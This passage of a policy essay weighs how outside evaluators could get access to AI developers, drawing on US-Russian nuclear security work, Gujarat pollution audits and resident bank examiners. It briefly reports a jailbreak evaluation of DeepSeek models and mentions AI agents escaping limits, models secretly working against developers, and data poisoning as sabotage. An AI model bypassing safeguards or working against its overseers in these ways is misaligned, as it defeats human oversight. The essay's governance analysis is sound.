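The new systems protected about 192 of the 603 metric tons of material that the department considered at risk of theft. At the weapons laboratories, American teams could enter 34 buildings, and 32 buildings had new systems. The 32 may not all be among the 34, but the figures suggest that lack of access delayed the work there more than lack of money or skill did.

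In 1999 the US Department of Energy suspended new work at six Russian weapons sites because its teams could not get into the buildings. The six included Sarov and Snezhinsk, where American and Russian scientists had first made friends. The Russian scientists who had welcomed the Americans could not overrule the atomic energy ministry or Russia's secrecy laws. At Sarov, the Americans gave Russian staff equipment to install in some closed buildings, but the department's own reviewers still rated the risk of theft there as high.

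In 2000 the department began offering sites alternatives to full access. A site could supply photographs and videotapes from before and after the work, admit a single American, or have its director certify the result in writing. The department would pay once it had the agreed evidence. A year later, it had not reached any agreement on these terms.

Evidence such as photographs taken at installation can show that a site has a steel door, but not whether staff keep it shut. GAO staff toured nine Russian sites and found problems at three. One left the gate to its central nuclear store open and unattended so that employees didn't have to use the locks. At another, guards did not respond when the visitors set off a metal detector. A third kept nuclear material in old containers while some of the stronger ones it had received were empty.

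Access hardly improved. In 2003 GAO again attributed slow progress to a lack of access to sites, and found that the department had spent most of its money in the previous two years on work other than securing buildings. GAO's 2007 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* states that the department had spent about $1.3 billion on nuclear material sites in Russia and other countries by the end of fiscal year 2006. Russia still refused entry to two sites that GAO described as holding vast amounts of material.

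Most of the cooperation ended in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russian sites had by then generally become better at maintaining their systems, though concerns remained, according to HSToday's summary of a later GAO review. Outsiders now know little about the condition of individual sites because no American can visit them. The Russian government refused GAO's request to interview Russian officials and site staff for that review.

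Hecker (2023), who helped create the programme, writes in the epilogue to his history that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true: nobody stole a weapon, and very little material went missing. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the programme and how much to Russian guards or luck. GAO noted in 1996 that the authorities had caught nuclear smugglers only by chance, so some thefts may have gone unnoticed. But the upgraded sites were clearly harder to rob than the Kurchatov building with the unarmed guard.

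### Why the Russians agreed

Professional pride mattered from the start. Alexander Pavlovskii, the Sarov physicist who led the early scientific work, told his hosts at Los Alamos that the Russians did not want welfare. They considered themselves the Americans' equals, and working with Los Alamos would raise their standing with their own government. They at first dismissed an international centre that offered them money for civilian research. They told Hecker that on sensitive subjects they would rather deal with the other nuclear superpower than with a wider group of countries.

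The Russians still needed the money. Augustson and Phillips put a typical Russian weapons scientist's pay in 1996 at $30 to $50 a month. At the higher figure, a $100,000 contract would have covered the wages of about 170 scientists for a year. The help was also useful, because Russia had as much reason as the United States to fear a theft. Openness could also reassure the public. In December 1992 Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist at Sarov, proposed unclassified talks on weapon safety. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* explains that he and his colleagues hoped the talks would calm people who remembered Chernobyl.

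It probably helped that the visitors came to build something with the Russians rather than to publish a list of their failings. Even GAO did not name the site in its photograph of the open gate, captioning it only as a Russian nuclear facility. But public criticism did not always prevent access. In August 1994 The New York Times ran a front-page story on weak controls over Russian nuclear material, including the disks at Obninsk, and the institute still admitted an American team that November.

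The arrangement also depended on a few people. When Pavlovskii died in February 1993, the Americans feared for the collaboration. American money presumably mattered less as Russia's economy recovered in the 2000s, while the secrecy laws stayed in place. By 2014 neither government had much reason to protect the programme from their wider dispute.

### What exists for Chinese developers

Outsiders can already study many Chinese models closely because the developers publish the weights. In September 2025 the American testing center, CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own servers, so it did not need DeepSeek's consent. When the testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the evaluation.

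The weights also give testers white-box access to the model, but they don't show how DeepSeek trained it, what the company uses internally or whether its agents have ever escaped their limits. DeepSeek was also unlikely to invite testers in after the American commerce secretary cited the test results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI in July 2025. The framework sets limits that a model should never cross, and warning levels that come before those limits. Joint authorship gives Concordia a say in the rules the laboratory adopts, but does not in itself give it access to unreleased models, internal messages or private interviews with staff. A Chinese developer may have admitted outside evaluators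 without announcing it.

Scientific dialogues involve even less access, since the participants don't inspect anything. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought leading Chinese and Western researchers together to write joint statements. In Beijing in 2024, they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The meetings also let participants get to know one another, as the weapons scientists did in Geneva.

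The two governments added an official channel in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which give the dialogue different names but both describe it as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with a separate channel for reporting incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not settle which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose.

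In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging methods would be useful, but each country would still test its own developers' models.

The governments can use the incident channel only for incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

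### Espionage and export rules

Some Americans in the 1990s suspected that the Los Alamos scientists were giving away secrets or had become spies. An evaluator moving between American and Chinese developers would face the same suspicion. Visitors to Sarov had to apply six weeks ahead and hand over their cameras and computers at the city limits, but these rules would not stop an evaluator from remembering a training method.

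Laws in both countries also restrict access. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The rules do not cover published material, so a Chinese researcher may study an open model freely. But a Chinese evaluator inside an American developer might need a licence to see technical details of its advanced chips, and the company would have to separate out the controlled files before the visit. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data that bear on national security, without clearly defining them. A Chinese engineer who answered a foreign evaluator's question could therefore risk prosecution.

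The Russian precedent is also weaker because the incentives differ. The leading Chinese developers don't need $100,000 from a foreign laboratory, and they compete with American companies for customers, which Sarov never did. Equal treatment may still matter to them. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the new dialogue as resting on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Under reciprocity, Americans who want access to a Chinese developer would have to expect Chinese evaluators to ask for the same in California.

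### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that the United States and China could enforce an agreed slowdown in AI development by placing inspectors in each other's leading companies. Inspectors would work alongside staff, question them, and have read-only access to messages, code and records of what the computers were running. They would look first at the jobs using the most computing power and check whether any broke the agreement, for instance by letting AI systems develop their successors on their own.

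The essay argues that human inspectors could monitor a slowdown now and that only political will is missing. It is responding to critics who say a slowdown must wait for monitoring technology that protects secrets and defeats state-sponsored cheating. Its claim that inspectors need not wait for this technology is fairly persuasive, because companies already keep most of the records inspectors would want, and METR's six people at Anthropic have a limited version of this access.

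The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker. The essay points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, but the warheads could be covered so that inspectors didn't learn how they worked. Inspectors at an AI company would have to read the research to tell whether a training run made a model safer or more capable. This is closer to reading the design files at Sarov, and Russia refused to open even many of its storage buildings.

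The essay argues that inspection would do little to expose trade secrets because states can already steal them by bribing staff or hacking. But theft is slow and incomplete, and may yield an outdated version, whereas an inspector would see everything as it happened. The leading country would lose more from inspection. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

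Inspection could also help a rival carry out sabotage. The essay suggests that if either country refused or withdrew access, the other could slow its AI development by sabotaging chip suppliers or poisoning training data. An inspector who has read a company's code and watched its data centres would know what to target. A government that knows its rival is keeping sabotage as an option has good reason to refuse inspectors, even if it sincerely wants a slowdown.

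Inspectors must also find undeclared projects. The essay proposes counting chips from their manufacturers' records and checking the totals against satellite images and electricity use. If a country has two million advanced chips and this method is accurate to within 5%, the count could miss as many as 100,000, about as many as xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. The method would expose a very large secret programme but might miss a smaller one that was still significant.

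A lack of political will explains the Russian case only if the term is defined broadly. Both governments wanted to protect the uranium, the United States paid for most of the work, and ministers signed agreements to open more sites. Yet seven years after the laboratories began the work, 93 of the 127 buildings at the weapons sites were still closed. If every refusal by a ministry or security service counts as a lack of political will, the essay's claim is true by definition, but it doesn't help anyone get a refusal reversed.

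The laboratories started with work that neither side had to hide. American and Chinese testers could start the same way, with a model whose weights anyone can download. Both teams would run the same dangerous-capability tests on their own computers, then compare results and work out why they differed. Neither team would have to enter the other's buildings, and each would learn whether the other was competent and candid.

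## Who pays the evaluator and how long it stays: pollution audits and bank supervision

The United States wanted to see inside Russian nuclear sites, and it paid for most of the security work there. Most auditors, however, get their money from the company they audit, which chooses them and can replace them the next year. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the state's pollution regulator took the choice of auditor away from about half of a group of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened to the audits and the pollution.

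### Buying a clean report in Gujarat

Under a 1996 court order, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to send the regulator an audit every year. Each plant hired a certified private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure what came out of the chimneys and drains. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

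The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each one an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers based pay on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

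Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new rules cut this to about 5%.

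Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from using more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

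The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest measures mainly for extreme pollution. It warned of closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just above the limit. An accurate AI evaluation may likewise change little if nobody penalises the developer for what it reveals.

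### Why the package is hard to take apart

Duflo and colleagues changed several things together because they had too few plants to test each change alone and doubted that some would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and still write a false report. Re-checks would do little if plants kept hiring auditors for being lenient. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to cover the cost of the measurements.

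The accuracy bonus was the only change that started at a different time from the rest. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, and something else may have changed that season.

The old system offers some evidence about reforms that people now propose for AI. Gujarat already certified its auditors, could decertify those who cheated, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the reports were still false. Licensing and term limits apparently do little when the company chooses its next auditor.

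### Smoke and judgement

A second team can check a pollution reading a few days later against a fixed legal limit. Evaluators have no comparable way to check whether an AI model would secretly work against its developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results get less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents.

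A second team could re-check some of an AI evaluator's work, for example by rerunning a random fifth of the tests or confirming that a company monitors as many of its coding sessions as it claims. But two careful evaluators can read the same evidence and disagree in their final judgement about risk, so basing their pay on whether they agree would reward them for guessing each other's answer.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder still, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. Each year without a catastrophe slightly favours the lower estimate, but it would take about 56 such years in a row to favour it by ten to one.

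There is also little sign that AI evaluators invent data, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did. Bias among AI evaluators would more likely affect which problem they examine first or how firmly they word a criticism. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that payment can corrupt an auditor, but it can't show how much a developer's money would shift these judgements.

### Examiners with desks in the bank

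When Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal systems, it compared the arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In the United States, these inspectors come mainly from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

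Federal law allows OCC examiners to look into all of a national bank's affairs without an invitation and to question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime, and regulators can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its executives. In 2006 Congress also let banks show their regulators confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else, a protection that does not cover what Anthropic shows METR.

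Resident bank examiners spend much of their day reading risk reports and board papers. They also meet managers and check samples of loans or the models a bank uses to estimate its losses. They write to the bank about problems it must fix, follow up on earlier letters and contribute to a rating of its condition. The public sees almost none of this, because the ratings and reports are confidential and examiners who disclose them can face prosecution. Unlike a bank examiner, METR can publish findings, but it cannot order Anthropic to fix problems.

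Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag, argued that the comparison with bank supervision is unfavorable to Anthropic because large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency alone had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase.

Even they missed the London trades that cost the bank at least $6.2 billion that year. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio out of routine reports to the OCC and answered questions with blanket assurances.

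### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim's confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described a staff that deferred to the banks it supervised. One employee told the reviewers, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The report also described employees who were afraid to contradict their managers and a habit of seeking consensus that weakened findings.

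That remark is one person's impression, but the New York Fed itself commissioned the review that led to the report. Much of the trouble Beim described was inside the regulator. An examiner with a strong finding had to get it past several layers of colleagues who preferred a milder one. Changing who pays would not have helped, since no bank was paying these examiners to be lenient.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs from an office inside the bank. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months, and she sued in 2013, alleging that her superiors had pressed her to change the finding. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In recordings that ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published in 2014, a senior supervisor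 calls a Goldman transaction "legal but shady", but the examiners then raise it only gently with the bank.

The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its integrity and said it had dismissed Segarra because of her performance. A federal judge threw out the case in 2014 because the Fed guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation, and an appeals court agreed. Neither court decided whether she had been right about Goldman. The recordings give some support to Beim's account of deference, but a selection from one team's meetings can't show how common deference was.

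The OCC had meanwhile begun to question whether examiners should work inside banks at all. It had invited senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its work, and in 2014 it considered moving some resident examiners back to its own offices. Examiners might find it easier to criticise bank staff they no longer meet at lunch. But they would also miss chance remarks in the corridor, and hearing such remarks is one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators at AI developers. The practice of placing examiners in the largest banks continued.

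### Whether closer supervision works

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) tested the broader question with data on many more banks in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors. A bank that ranks near the top in one district might rank much lower in another, so they could compare similar banks that received different amounts of supervision. The banks that received more held safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

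Another test came in 1983, when the federal body supervising savings and loan associations in Texas and nearby states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas and most of the supervisory staff did not go. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche found that the associations then took more risk and failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere.

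Physical closeness between examiners and banks also seems to help. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) studied banks whose local OCC office closed. After the closures, the banks paid out cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail. This is evidence against the idea that local examiners had been captured, because in that case the closures should have done no harm and might even have helped.

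The evidence that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job is weaker than one might expect. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more regulators left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement. This fits an innocent explanation, that strict rules make people who understand them more valuable to banks.

In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal and the same three economists studied banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a preset schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers attributed the states' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. They found no support for a link between leniency and the supervisors' later jobs.

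The evidence from outside banking is less comforting. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AI evaluators may be more like these examiners than like bank supervisors, because they often make individual judgements about companies that would like to employ them. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have recently overseen, and OpenAI's cooling-off rules presumably have a similar purpose.

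These banking results make it hard to argue that evaluators should keep their distance from AI developers. But most of them concern ordinary banks, where examiners visit for a few weeks, and they compare averages, so they don't show what happens to a small team that spends five years in one company's offices. The accounts from the New York Fed are still better evidence on that.

### Accenture's two roles

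On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty is to test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

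Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with a practice built around Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging safety report could therefore hurt sales of a system that Accenture's consultants install. That risk may influence Accenture more than the evaluation fee does.

Financial auditing has long had the same problem. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Lee and Crenshaw (2020), then members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, objected to looser independence rules. They noted that the four largest accounting firms earned close to two-thirds of their revenue from consulting, tax and other services, which gives an auditor a reason to protect its wider relationship with the client. American rules still generally bar an accounting firm from auditing a public company with which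 it has a direct business relationship. If these rules applied to AI evaluation, Accenture would have difficulty qualifying as an evaluator.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers signed their open letter on embedded evaluators. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter asks that evaluators not be owned or governed by the leading AI companies, not have "other significant commercial business with them", and not accept payment that depends on their findings. These terms allow a fixed fee. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic ties Accenture's fee to results, though an evaluator that wants its contract renewed is under some of the same pressure. The joint business group is much harder to reconcile with the letter, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed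 out.

Anthropic said it was paying its evaluator, Accenture, because of the "importance and urgency of this work." It said that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and that governments or a common pool should fund it in the long term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, highlighted this admission that the company's own arrangement was not the right one. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

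Urgency is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay an evaluator, since METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and a public fund would take time to set up. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a firm that sells Anthropic products. The company could have paid a firm without such ties, or given the money to a body that would choose the evaluator. There may be few large firms with the necessary skills and no stake in Claude, but Anthropic did not give that as a reason.

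### Evaluators who decline the money

METR relies on donors and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, less than a fifth of what donors later committed in six months. METR received no payment for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered outside assessors payment or free use of its models, that some declined, and that it never made payment conditional on results.

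Relying on donations doesn't remove every tie between an evaluator and the developers. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who question METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor who owns shares in a developer could lose money if METR published something alarming about that developer. METR could partly answer this criticism by disclosing which of its large donors hold such shares.

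Another nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has a similar rule against cash from leading AI companies and their executives. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, as saying that the institute took no compensation for an audit at Google DeepMind.

| Evaluator | Developer | Who pays for the work | Other reported ties or support |
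|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Joint business group built around Claude |
| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | METR, from donations | Free credits for research; critics cite links to Anthropic's investors and staff |
| Transluce | OpenAI | No payment from OpenAI | Devices, computing power and workspace from OpenAI |
| AVERI | Google DeepMind | No payment from Google DeepMind | None reported |

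An unpaid evaluator does not necessarily control what it publishes. Under an unpaid agreement, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the published summary, and METR approved the final text.

### Central funds, assignment and rotation

With a central fund, an evaluator's income no longer depends on satisfying one developer, provided that developers can't easily stop paying. If a single company supplies half of a voluntary $100 million fund, everyone involved will know that its departure would cost the evaluators $50 million.

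Compulsory fees are safer, but banks have been able to avoid them by switching regulators. Banks supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) must pay fees to fund it, yet for years a lender could change its legal form and move to another regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC in 2007 for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which drew between 12% and 15% of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision two years later. A fund for AI evaluation would need one set of rules for every developer, or at least no cheaper and more lenient alternative for developers to choose.

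Money from a common fund would do little if developers still chose their evaluators. Experts told Reuters that this choice is a concern at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose five organisations are qualified and one is unusually lenient. A developer that knows which one can hire it every year, whereas a lottery would pick it one year in five on average. Assignment also removes the reward for leniency, because a lenient reputation no longer attracts work.

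So few organisations are qualified that some will have conflicts of interest. A developer should be able to object to an assigned evaluator for a stated reason, such as a security risk, and a third party would have to rule on the objection. A government body is the obvious choice, though the American testing center is a weak candidate for now because of its recent troubles.

The policy nonprofit Fathom has proposed that governments license "independent verification organizations" to test AI companies. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". The FRONTIER Act includes this proposal, and in September Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed one bill that sets up a framework for such organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Licensing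 helps if the government checks evaluators' work and withdraws licences from those who do it badly. But Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and if developers can shop among licensed evaluators, the new system will have the same weakness as Gujarat's old one.

Rotation can limit capture, but it has greater drawbacks at an AI developer than at a textile plant. If a team needs six months to learn a company's systems, that takes up half of a one-year term but only a sixth of a three-year term. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client. Rotation also sends people who know one developer's secrets to its competitors, which is what the companies fear most.

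Amodei has called for "permanent embedded evaluators" in an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Evaluators can have a permanent presence at a company even if individual staff rotate. American bank regulators generally replace the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years while the rest of the team carries on. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and four of the six would always have at least a year's experience there.
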